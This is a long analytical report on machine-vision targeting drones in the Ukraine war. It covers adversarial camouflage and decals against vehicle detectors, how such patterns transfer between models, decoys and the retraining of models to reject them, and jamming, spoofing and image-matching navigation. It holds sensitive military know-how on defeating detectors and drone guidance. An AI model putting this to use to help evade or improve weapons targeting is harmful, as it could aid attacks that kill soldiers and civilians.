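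*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in choosing the pattern with the lowest average detection score across views. For example, a vehicle with pattern A might score 0.35 from each of four directions, while one with pattern B scores 0.1 from three directions and 0.9 from the fourth. Pattern B has the lower average, 0.30, so the search would select it. But at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the vehicle with pattern A from all four directions and detects the one with pattern B from the fourth. Lou and colleagues' program therefore looks for the views in which a pattern does worst and improves the pattern for those views. They report that this cut the detector's average precision by about 6 per cent more than the best rival method, both in simulation and in physical tests.

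An attacker seldom has the model that the weapon carries, unless they capture a drone more or less intact. Instead, they tune the pattern on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools detectors it was not tuned on. Transfer is possible because detectors trained for the same task often rely on similar features.

### Scale models, edited photographs and a printed shirt

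Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest physical results in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They computed one pattern to cover the whole body of a car. They tuned it in a driving simulator on four dissimilar detectors at once, using views from 5 to 40 metres away. They then covered a 1:18 scale model with the printed pattern and photographed it from various angles and distances. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50 per cent.

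The pattern succeeded in 66 per cent of cases against the four detectors used in the search. Against detectors left out of the search, it succeeded in 73 per cent of cases for convolutional networks, a long-established design, and 71 per cent for transformers, a newer one. The team had picked the four to be as different from one another as possible, and some of them were probably harder to fool than average, which may explain why the pattern did better against unfamiliar detectors. All the rates were about 10 percentage points lower than in the simulator, and they include cars that a detector would have missed under any busy pattern.

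For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs taken from above. The new paint had to lower a detector's score and match either the surroundings or something common in that kind of scene, such as trees around a car park.

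On aerial photographs of New Zealand, the repainting cut the detectors' average precision from about 98 to between 11 and 28, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 0.5. Detectors not used in the training scored between 11 and 39.

These drops are large, but the generator made a new camouflage for every photograph, so each one had to work from only one viewpoint. The paint on a real truck has to work from every direction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model materials, three-dimensional shape or changes of viewpoint. In their physical test, they projected the images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, so the effect survived a real camera, but the test used projected light rather than paint. They also asked people which method's vehicle best matched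 the reference scenery, but not whether they could spot the vehicle.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed their pattern from a flying drone, though on a person rather than a vehicle. A volunteer wore it outdoors, printed on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, while changing pose and distance. The researchers report that the pattern remained effective against several detectors.

### Subtracting the effect of an ordinary sticker

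A detector may miss a vehicle simply because something large is stuck to it. To measure what the computation adds, researchers have to compare the computed pattern with an ordinary one of the same size. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a study of flat printed stickers on vehicle roofs, makes this comparison for every result.

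The researchers used ten vehicles in a simulated city. They computed a decal 2 metres square on seven of them and tested it on the other three, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 views from heights of about 19 to 63 metres. They computed the decal using one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes, and then tried it on nine other models. Each time, they also tested an ordinary decal, with an unaltered design, at the same size on the same vehicles.

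A test counted as a success when a model found the vehicle without a decal but missed it with one. The table gives the results for the four detectors, using a version of the decal limited to colours the team's printer could produce.

| Detector | Vehicles lost with the computed decal | Vehicles lost with the ordinary decal | Share of the losses that the ordinary decal explains |
|---|---|---|---|
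| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |

The computed decal rarely worked, and for three of the four detectors, most of its successes came from the presence of an added object, whatever its pattern. Shrestha and colleagues put this share at one half to nine tenths, but in their own figures for Faster R-CNN it is about a third. Even in the most effective pairing of decal and detector, the computed decal beat the ordinary one by only 2.6 percentage points.

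The detectors also often missed vehicles by only a small margin. In the examples shown where RetinaNet missed a vehicle, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, RetinaNet would have reported these vehicles again, but with more false alarms.

Fang and colleagues found something similar when they compared their repainting with two published methods that place a small computed patch on the vehicle. The patches barely affected the detectors on the aerial photographs, where average precision was still between 89 and 97.

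Segmentation models were far more vulnerable, but the effect varied between models. The printable decal made DeepLabv3 lose 77 per cent of the vehicles, against 17 per cent for the ordinary decal. SegFormer-B2 lost under 2 per cent, although it is a larger version of SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model the decal was meant to fool. On the box truck, both kinds of decal helped SegFormer-B0. It had been missing much of the truck's plain white box body, and any object on the roof made the area look more like part of a vehicle.

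### Twenty-one photographs and no success

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without it. They scaled the camera distance to match a drone at a given height, and 21 pairs fell within the range they had simulated. In all 21, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

With no successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 independent failures would be 0.867^21, or 5 per cent, so the team gives 13.3 per cent as an upper bound. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent for views from nearly overhead, just below that bound, so the test cannot show that the decal works worse in reality than in simulation.

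The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera positions, each photographed in three kinds of light, and photographs from the same position are not independent. Counting each position once would raise the bound to about 35 per cent. The only success came in a pair that the team had excluded because the camera was too close for the simulated range.

Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that fooling overhead detectors with printed patches was much harder than earlier work had suggested, and Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. A third study, by Du and colleagues, put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack did carry over to the physical world. None of the 2026 experiments described here put a pattern on a full-size vehicle and filmed it from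 the air.

### Why covering the whole object works better

The decal and the wrapped scale car give such different results partly because they cover different amounts of the vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares the two approaches on pictures of people. Its patterns look like ordinary splinter camouflage, with angular patches in a few fixed colours, and the paper compares each one with a random pattern in the same colours.

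The computed pattern lowered average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than the random one when used as a patch placed on the person, but by 0.32 to 0.43 more when used as clothing. Computing the pattern therefore makes a large difference when the pattern covers most of the object, at least in digital images.

The decal also had a harder task because a single design had to work on every vehicle from every angle. Shrestha and colleagues tested the effect of this on 24 views from nearly overhead, using the segmentation model from the search. The shared printable decal hid the vehicle in 42 per cent of these views, while separate printable decals computed for each view hid it in all of them. The separate decals made the model miss 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. The shared one made it miss only 3 per cent and acted mostly like a cover over part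 of the roof.

The team treats the separate decals as an upper limit, since nobody can change a truck's decal for each camera angle. Fang's results on aerial photographs are closer to this limit than to what a real paint job would achieve, because each photograph had its own camouflage.

### Height, angle and colour

A pattern can mislead a model only if the camera records it. In simulated near-overhead views, the printed-colour decal had a 69 per cent success rate against SegFormer-B0 at 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel, and each pixel covers more of the roof as the drone climbs.

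Targeting drones often look from much farther away. On the earlier example's drone camera, a decal 2 metres wide spans about 11 pixels at 100 metres but only two at 500, too few to show much more than an average colour. In Brave1's trial, the software had to lock onto a vehicle from at least 500 metres, so a roof decal would have been useless at that point. A whole-body pattern with large shapes would be visible from farther away, but at 500 metres the truck itself is tiny in the picture. Closer in, a pattern could still matter to software that relies on learned classes to keep tracking its target.

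The viewing angle also matters. Against SegFormer-B0, the decal worked in 29 per cent of views within 10 degrees of straight down and in none beyond 60 degrees, where the roof appears as a thin strip. A drone approaching low over a road would see mostly the truck's front or side. Each team tuned its pattern for a limited range of views. Liu and colleagues used camera angles up to 50 degrees above the horizontal, and Yan and colleagues used angles between 2 and 18 degrees, almost level with the person. A drone that searches from high up and then dives passes through a wider range of angles than either team used.

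Printing weakens patterns less predictably. In the decal study, the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than specified. But when the search used only printable colours, the decal became more effective against three of six conventional segmentation models and less effective against two of the four detectors. The choice of colours mattered more than their vividness. Three palettes with the same number of colours and the same intended brightness and vividness had success rates ranging from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent.

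In the Fraunhofer experiments, when the team kept a computed pattern's shapes but replaced its whole palette, the pattern performed about as poorly as a random one. Changing a single colour had a much smaller effect. Mud, dust and fading shift all of a vehicle's colours at once, so a computed pattern could lose much of its effect in use, though the experiments did not test this.

### One model or several

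Of the conditions that affect whether a pattern works, drone makers control the detection model. Yan and colleagues computed one clothing pattern using the detector Faster R-CNN and another using YOLOv8, then tested both against eight detectors in simulation. The table shows how often each detector failed to find the person wearing the pattern.

| Detector tested | Pattern tuned on Faster R-CNN | Pattern tuned on YOLOv8 |
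|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

The pattern tuned on YOLOv8 hides the person from that model 67 per cent of the time. If two drones running YOLOv8 search for the same person from nearly the same direction, they will usually fail together, because they process nearly identical pictures with the same model. The second drone therefore adds little. If one of the two runs YOLOv9 instead, the person can escape both at most 14 per cent of the time, because the pattern hides the person from YOLOv9 only that often. This is the main argument against giving a whole fleet one frozen model.

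The benefit of mixing models depends on how the attacker made the pattern. Against the pattern tuned on Faster R-CNN, a YOLOv8 drone paired with a YOLOv9 drone could still miss the person up to 56 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than YOLOv8 alone. If the fleet acts whenever either model reports a target, it also takes on the false alarms of both.

Mixing models that resemble each other does not help much either. Liu and colleagues measured how similarly detectors respond to changes in a pattern. A pattern tuned on two closely related detectors transferred far worse than one tuned on two dissimilar detectors. Going from two dissimilar detectors to four improved transfer further, and the resulting pattern fooled unfamiliar detectors in more than 70 per cent of the photographs of the scale car. A fifth added almost nothing because the other four already covered its weaknesses.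 These measurements could help a maker choose which models to mix, but an attacker can also use them to prepare for a mixed fleet.

Replacing the model also helps unevenly. The pattern tuned on YOLOv8 loses most of its effect if the makers switch to YOLOv9. But in the Fraunhofer study, the patterns tuned on YOLOv10b had their greatest effect on the related YOLOv10s, lowering average precision by 0.51. They lowered it by only 0.18 for YOLOv9e but by 0.50 for the smaller YOLOv9s. Switching to a different version therefore may not protect against a pattern, and DeepLabv3's result in the decal study shows that a model the attacker never saw can be more vulnerable than the one they tuned on. A maker could test a replacement against known patterns before issuing it.

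These transfer experiments are indirect evidence, because they swap one trained detector for another and do not follow a fleet through an update. None of them retrained the same model on new footage, which is cheaper than switching to a different detector. Other defences try to find a patch in the image and smooth or paint over it before the image reaches the detector. Shrestha and colleagues list several, including one designed for drones, but did not test any. They suspect that a printable decal may be harder to find than the patches such defences usually face, because it has less fine detail. If a pattern covered the whole vehicle, removing it would remove the vehicle as well.

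An opponent who captures a drone and extracts its model could tune a whole-body pattern to it, and every drone with that model would have the same weakness. On the present evidence, this is a serious risk for software that searches for targets by itself at close range, a much smaller one at several hundred metres, and hardly any for a drone whose operator has already chosen the target. The opponent would also have to print the pattern, fit it to the vehicles and keep it clean, and may have to repeat that work on every vehicle once the makers switch to a sufficiently different model.

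## What do decoys do to a model that cannot learn about them?

A decoy makes a model report a vehicle that isn't there, so the drone is wasted on plywood or nylon, whereas paint and computed patterns are meant to make the model overlook a real vehicle. The aircraft outlines that Russia painted on its airfields were flat decoys. Both armies in Ukraine now put out full-size replicas of almost everything they own, from radars and grenade launchers to tanks and soldiers. For some types of weapon, at least half of those in the field are fake, according to BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*.

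### Why a good replica gets a high score

Suppose developers train a model to find rocket launchers, using pictures of launchers and pictures of fields, sheds and lorries. If none of the pictures show a wooden launcher, the training doesn't teach the model to tell wood from steel. Unlike a zebra-striped truck, a replica with the right outline, tubes and wheels closely resembles the training images. It has every feature the model learned, so it gets a high score.

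Raising the confidence threshold normally reduces false alarms but increases misses. Against decoys, it can increase misses without removing the false alarms, because crews hide real launchers under nets, while a decoy has to be found to be useful. If the netted launcher scores 0.55 and the decoy in the open scores 0.80, a threshold of 0.7 removes the launcher and keeps the decoy.

Mistaken labels can make this worse, because a decoy that fools the people labelling the training footage is recorded as a launcher. By early 2023, Russia's defence ministry had announced the destruction of 35 HIMARS, American rocket launchers, when Ukraine had received 20, according to Zerkalo.az's *Из-за войны в Украине спрос на надувные советские танки подскочил на 30%*. Some of the excess may be propaganda, so it is not a count of decoys hit. But if strikes on decoys were archived as successes, that footage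 would train the next model to identify decoys as launchers.

### Cues that can separate the two

Developers can add a class for decoys if they have labelled pictures in which decoys look different from real targets. These are the main cues, and how decoy makers already imitate them.

| Cue | What gives a poor decoy away | How makers and crews imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Plywood has no warm engine | Built-in heaters |
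| Ground marks | No tracks lead to it | Fake tracks, wheel ruts, ammunition crates, toilets |
| Shape | An inflatable barrel sags | Aluminium tubes inside the barrel |
| Radio and radar | It transmits nothing | False radio traffic, radar reflectors |
| Movement | It stays where it is | Crews reposition it or mount it on a truck |
| Behaviour over days | Nobody comes or goes | A team stays nearby and tends it |

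Glavcom's *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Telegraph investigation, describes the missing tracks and the drooping gun. It adds that missing tracks are a weak clue, since Russian soldiers can make tracks by hand.

A drone's camera can use only some of these cues, because an ordinary camera records neither heat nor radio signals. A vehicle 500 metres away fills so few pixels that a sagging barrel would be invisible until the drone was much closer. A British officer said in a Times report, relayed by Euromaidan Press (2025), that Britain sends Ukraine printed replicas of its own equipment that look real from 25 metres. A drone diving at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres in one second.

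Cruder replicas can also be good enough. Two US air defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe Ukraine's copies of the Patriot air defence system as "medium fidelity". The copies are convincing because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with poor video. A model that sees its target for a few seconds cannot judge its behaviour over days, so that task falls to reconnaissance crews who return to the same place.

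### What decoys cost, and who says so

Volunteers in western Ukraine built up to 200 copies of the Stugna, an anti-tank missile launcher. Their coordinator says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) that they first paid $78 to $104 for each copy and later about $26. The steel company Metinvest said in 2023 that it had delivered more than 250 replica guns and radars. Its copy of the M777 towed howitzer costs about £800 to make, compared with about £3 million for a real one, according to NZ Herald. Zerkalo.az reports that the Czech company Inflatech charges up to $100,000 for an inflatable decoy that the company says will last at least 50 uses.

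Pavlo Narozhny's volunteer group builds plywood M777s for $500 to $600 each. Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each, according to the BBC. Narozhny claims that one copy, nicknamed Tolya, has survived at least 14 Lancets in more than a year, and that soldiers repaired it with sticky tape and screws each time. If that is right, Russia spent about $490,000 on Lancets to attack it. In 2022, a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that wooden HIMARS had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. Estimates of a Kalibr's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million.

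Russia buys inflatables too. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports that Chinese suppliers sell some replica aircraft for a few hundred dollars. Russian imports under the relevant customs code came to at least $121.8 million, but the code also covers camping and sports goods, so the total does not show the military share.

Most of these figures come from people who make, issue or sell decoys, or from officials who benefit when the enemy doubts what it sees. Most also concern people who were fooled while choosing targets from video. A Russian munition hit a fake F-16 fighter at Ukraine's Kanatove airfield, but it is unclear from the report whether a person or software picked the target. I found no public case in which recognition software clearly chose a decoy on its own.

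### Decoy drones

Russia also sends cheap unarmed drones among its armed Shahed attack drones. A radar has to distinguish them with even less information than a camera provides. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the Associated Press that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Makers fit decoys with devices that strengthen the radar echo, so a small foam aircraft looks as large as an armed one.

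Two sources in Associated Press' *Operation False Target* said that more than half of the drones launched in late 2024 were unarmed. One of them, a person familiar with Russian production, said the factory was building about 40 unarmed drones and around 10 armed ones a day, at an estimated $50,000 for each armed drone. The air force spokesman later told the BBC that the split was about fifty-fifty.

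Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that a decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500. If a decoy costs close to $10,000, shooting it down with a Sting is cheaper than building it.

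### A worked example

In a hypothetical area with 100 real launchers and 300 decoys, one model flags 90 per cent of both because it can't tell them apart. A retrained model flags 80 per cent of the real launchers and only 20 per cent of the decoys. We assume that the attacker sends one drone at each flagged object, that every drone hits, and that a decoy costs $550, so all 300 cost $165,000. The first column shows the first model with no decoys present.

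| | No decoys | Flags 90% of both | Flags 80% of launchers, 20% of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 90 | 360 | 140 |
| Launchers hit | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Share of strikes that hit a launcher | 100% | 25% | 57% |
| Cost with $35,000 drones | $3.15 million | $12.6 million | $4.9 million |
| Cost with $450 drones | $40,500 | $162,000 | $63,000 |
| Launchers hit with only 100 drones | 90 | 25 | 57 |

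With $35,000 drones, $165,000 worth of decoys costs the attacker an extra $9.45 million if the model can't tell them apart, and $1.75 million if it has been retrained. With drones at $450, roughly the price of an FPV drone with a guidance module, the extra cost is $121,500 at most. The defender has then spent more on decoys than the attacker has wasted on them, unless soldiers can patch the decoys up again. (A $450 drone today still needs a pilot to choose the target. The figure shows where prices are heading if that changes.)

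Even at $12.6 million, hitting 90 launchers is cheap if each costs millions. Decoys protect launchers mainly when drones are scarce. With only 100 drones, the undiscriminating model hits 25 launchers instead of 90, and the retrained one hits 57. With unlimited drones, the undiscriminating model hits 90 and the retrained one hits 80, because the retrained model rejects some real launchers. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones may not want to distinguish decoys from launchers.

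The share of strikes aimed at real launchers depends on the number of decoys as well as on the model. The British officer quoted by The Times said that as many as 30 decoys accompany each real vehicle. At that ratio, there would be 3,000 decoys for the 100 launchers, and the retrained model would send only 12 per cent of its strikes at launchers (80 out of 680). To get back to 57 per cent, it would have to flag no more than 2 per cent of the decoys.

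An anonymous source in Ukrainian decoy production told Ukrainska Pravda that, according to military experts, good use of decoys can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 per cent. The article gives no data to support that range. The same source warned that careless use prompts the enemy to look harder before firing.

### Does recognition software see through decoys?

CSIS claims, as a key finding of its report, that recognition software picks out decoys and camouflage that people miss. The claim rests on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Neither the finding nor the supporting chapter on target recognition gives a test with decoys, an error rate, or a case in which software rejected a decoy that a person had accepted.

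The details CSIS gives about particular systems offer little support for the claim. ZIR's list of target classes has no class for decoys. The defence ministry's test images, as CSIS describes them, include disguised tanks but no decoys, so a model could do well on them even if its training data had no inflatable tanks. The closest CSIS comes to describing a mechanism is the thermal camera on the X10D, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio. The camera measures temperature, which a human operator, not a model, uses to tell whether a vehicle has run recently.

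The claim could still hold for decoys that developers already know. Maurin argues that a decoy may exploit "a window of first exposure", after which a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as fake. He says that he is proposing this effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it.

This reading also fits the report's point that models need constant retraining. If so, the ability to reject decoys comes from the whole process of collecting footage, labelling it and issuing new versions, and a frozen copy on a drone has only the ability it had when its training ended.

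Retraining also starts late, because somebody must first discover that the object was fake. The two US officers write that analysts sometimes identify a decoy by reviewing the video of the attack, but that by then the decoy has served its purpose and the real unit has fired or moved. Capturing a decoy proves that it is fake, but may not help the model. After Russian troops took a dummy radar near Avdiivka in 2024, Russian channels said it was hard to recognise as a fake even from the ground. Labelled photographs of such a dummy would teach a model very little, because they look like photographs of the real radar.

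I think CSIS has better evidence for its claim about camouflage than for its claim about decoys. The Dutch experiment showed that training on disguised vehicles recovers part of the lost performance, while the decoy claim is a plausible opinion from people who build the software.

### When the decoy maker learns which cue counts

A decoy maker can find out what a model responds to without having a copy of it, by watching which decoys the drones attack and which they pass over. Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software, which CSIS says makes the systems difficult to reverse engineer, but encryption doesn't hide how the drones behave.

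Suppose the retrained model in the example rejects decoys because they are cold. The other side notices and puts heaters in all 300. If the model now flags 80 per cent of the decoys, as it does real launchers, it sends 80 strikes at launchers and 240 at decoys, so one strike in four is aimed at a launcher, as before. The model is now worse than the version it replaced, because it still misses launchers whose engines have been off all night and hits only 80 of the 100.

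Decoy makers have been adding cues in this way throughout the war. NZ Herald describes early fake HIMARS as wooden frames on pick-up trucks, and later ones as metal constructions with real heat and radar sources. Britain planned to send fake missiles with heat emitters alongside its Raven air defence system. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę* describes an advertisement by the Chinese maker Gauss in which a saleswoman says that a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and then asked for heating pads and metallic paint. The claim is marketing, and nobody has independently confirmed how well the heated models work in combat.

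If a model treats a cold vehicle with no tracks around it as a decoy, a real launcher can also pass for one if its crew lets the engine cool and sweeps the tracks away. Ukrainian Patriot units already strictly limit their radar emissions, and the two US officers say this makes the decoys more plausible, because a silent radar could be real or fake.

Imitating each cue takes money or labor from the decoy maker, which benefits the attacker even if the cue no longer distinguishes decoys from real weapons. A heater adds little to the cost of a plywood gun, but imitating movement and daily routine takes people. One Ukrainian company's fake HIMARS was mounted on a modified truck that a crew drove around to draw missiles. The Patriot decoys need a team nearby to move the launchers and visit them after a strike, which puts soldiers at risk near an object meant to draw fire.

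A decoy doesn't have to move to fool a model that scores each frame separately. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside them, imitating the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN thinks they are probably there to distract drones with machine vision, such as the Hornet. A person who watched one of these crews for a minute might notice that nobody moved. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

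## What can jamming and spoofing still do to a drone that guides itself?

Paint, computed patterns and decoys affect the camera's picture, while jamming and spoofing affect radio signals. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A drone can depend on three such signals, as well as on its camera, which needs no radio.

| What the drone uses | What it provides | Effect of jamming | Effect of a false signal |
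|---|---|---|---|
| Control link | The pilot's commands | The drone does whatever its makers programmed for a lost link | The drone carries out the opponent's commands |
| Video link | The picture on the pilot's screen | The pilot can't see where the drone is going | The pilot would see a false picture |
| Satellite navigation | The drone's position | The drone estimates its position from its own motion and drifts off course | The drone computes a wrong position and steers by it |
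| Its own camera | A view of the ground and the target | None, though fog, smoke or glare can hide the view | None by radio, though decoys and paint can mislead the software |

A drone's response to losing its control link depends on its programming. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes how a Ukrainian unit exploits Russian drones that turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also imitated the Russian operators by sending a command to reconnect. The drones disconnected from their real controller, found no other and fell to the ground.

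Neither jamming nor spoofing works against a drone that has locked onto its target and no longer acts on radio commands. But some makers want the pilot to be able to call off an attack. According to Kyiv Post, the Ukrainian company TAF Drones advertises a guidance module that can abort an attack in mid-flight. If the pilot gives that order by radio, the drone's receiver has to stay on, and an opponent could try to fake the order.

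### Why the link fails near the target

Jamming works when the noise at the receiver is strong enough relative to the signal. The receiver for the pilot's commands is on the drone, which flies away from the pilot and towards the jammer. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 300 metres from the truck, the noise it receives is more than 1,000 times as strong as the commands.

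Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. The pilot's radio and the drone's jump between channels in a sequence known only to them, so a jammer has to spread its power over all the channels. With 100 channels, the noise at 300 metres would be only about ten times as strong as the commands. The two would be equally strong about 900 metres from the truck, instead of halfway along the route.

The Estonian company KrattWorks says its reconnaissance drone, the Ghost Dragon, has a radio that hops over a wide band, detection of false satellite signals, and flight modes for difficult conditions. The company's product description, published by sUAS News as *Krattworks Ghost Dragon ISR* (2024), also says that a cable lets the pilot sit up to 100 metres from his antenna, which helps him stay hidden.

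The video link runs the other way, from the drone to a receiver beside the pilot. A jammer on the truck is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so the drone's approach gives the jammer no extra advantage. The pilot can therefore still receive video after commands stop reaching the drone, unless the jammer is much more powerful than the drone's small transmitter or the drone drops behind a hill.

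### What jamming still achieves after the lock

A drone with onboard guidance doesn't need a link on the last stretch, which Breaking Defense (2025), interviewing Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, puts at 100 to 1,000 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that the Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which locked onto its target and carried on after losing the signal. An opponent who intercepts such video can learn from it how the guidance behaves.

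Jamming still makes the attack harder, because the pilot has to lock on before the link fails. TAF Drones said in June 2025 that its guidance module could track a stationary target from up to 500 metres away, but a moving one from only 150. A jammer that cuts the link 300 metres from a truck would therefore protect it while it is moving, but a pilot could still lock onto it when it is parked.

Newer modules have closed that gap. Six of seven makers passed the September 2026 trial, which required a lock on a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres. A jammer that reaches 300 metres takes effect too late to stop these modules. It would need about four times the power to cut the same link at 600 metres and about eleven times at a kilometre, which would drain batteries faster and make the truck easier to locate by its transmissions.

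An early lock is less reliable, though. From 500 metres, where a truck spans only nine pixels on the camera in the earlier example, the pilot has little chance of telling a truck from a plywood copy, or a military truck from a civilian one. Jamming therefore makes decoys and disguises more effective, even against a human. The software also has to follow the target for longer. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour takes 15 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a truck travelling at 60 moves 250 metres in that time.

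During those seconds nobody can correct a mistake. CSIS says Ukrainian operators can override a drone's autonomous functions, but both an override and a radioed order to abort require a working link. If the lock slips from a truck to a shed, or a civilian car pulls in front of the truck, the pilot may see it happen and be unable to intervene. The Lancet that swerved into debris in 2024 may have failed this way, though the footage doesn't show whether its operator still had control.

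### The footage that never arrives

When jamming or terrain cuts the video link, the drone's makers also lose footage of the final approach. That footage is the most useful for improving the model because it shows whether the software kept tracking the target.

The footage that gets through jamming is biased because armies put their jammers around valuable equipment. Developers therefore receive more video of poorly protected trucks than of well-protected launchers, and a model trained on that video would have the fewest examples of the most valuable targets. Units can film the strike with a second drone outside the jammed area, but its video is from another angle and doesn't show the attacking drone's view.

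Russia may have the same problem. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who advises Ukraine's president, said on 15 October 2026 that Russian Telegram channels were offering rewards for videos of Geran drones (the Russian name for Shaheds) hitting their targets. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash*, he says nobody had asked for such videos in four years and infers that Russia wants to check how its new target-recognition software performs in combat. He may be right, but an army also wants such videos to learn what it hit.

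### False positions and pictures of the ground

Satellite navigation matters little to an FPV pilot, who steers by video, but a great deal to a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to a fixed address. The Belfer Center explains that if an opponent broadcasts false satellite signals, the receiver computes a wrong position. Software can often detect this by comparing the satellite reading with other sources. If the reading jumps 3 kilometres in a second while the motion sensors register steady flight, the satellite position is wrong.

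A drone that detects the false signal still has to estimate its position without satellites, using its speed and heading, and small errors accumulate. A heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres.

Image matching can correct the drift. Before the flight, the crew loads pictures of the terrain in which every point has known coordinates. In flight, the camera photographs the ground, and the software scales and rotates the photograph to fit the stored picture. It then compares the two at many positions around the drone's expected position and takes the best match as the true one. If the drone finds a match every 10 kilometres, the heading error in the example adds at most about 175 metres between matches to the error of the match itself.

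The American satellite company Maxar sells one version, called Raptor. It matches the camera picture to a three-dimensional map built from satellite images, according to Defense One (2025). Raptor can combine the result with data from motion sensors, satellite signals and visual odometry, which estimates movement from how the ground shifts between video frames.

In the autumn of 2026, Ukrainian sources reported image matching on Russia's main long-range drones. In Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*, Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the new Geran-4 carries a system called Susanin, which compares camera images with stored reference images throughout the flight. The K5 version of the Geran-5 has a similar system. The new Geran-4 also has an American-made magnetometer, which works as a precise compass and reduces gyroscope drift.

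In UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*, Beskrestnov said that even Google's satellite pictures are good enough for basic navigation, and that Russia had long used the technique on smaller drones such as the Lancet. He expects it to spread to cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

Traditional jamming has no direct effect on image matching, but it can still make a drone less accurate. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* calls Susanin a backup because it is less accurate than satellite navigation, so jamming helps the defender if it forces a drone to rely on Susanin. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare in Ukraine's Ground Forces, makes the same argument about cruise missiles in Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*.

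He claims that electronic warfare neutralises more than half of Russia's aerial targets. In Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's Drive To Defeat The Dreaded Shahed Drone*, an air force spokesman gave a lower figure of nearly half of the drones on some nights. Both men represent the forces that do the jamming, and a "neutralised" drone may only have missed its target by a long way.

A drone that misses its target over a city can still kill people. On 2 December 2026 Beskrestnov wrote that Kyiv had two jamming "domes", one against satellite navigation and one against radio control, and that the Shaheds were therefore striking essentially at random under autonomous guidance. Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* quotes him as saying that Ukraine depends on imported missiles to shoot down such drones. According to the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, he said that a Shahed that can't find its target normally keeps searching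 until its fuel runs out, but that a different algorithm can make it attack almost anywhere.

### Stored maps age too

A stored map is frozen, like a targeting model. It shows the ground as it looked on the day of the photograph, and the drone can't update it in flight. UNN reports that the accuracy of the Geran's system varies with the light, the season and the length of shadows. At noon in Kyiv, a building 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 5 metres in late June and about 35 metres in late December.

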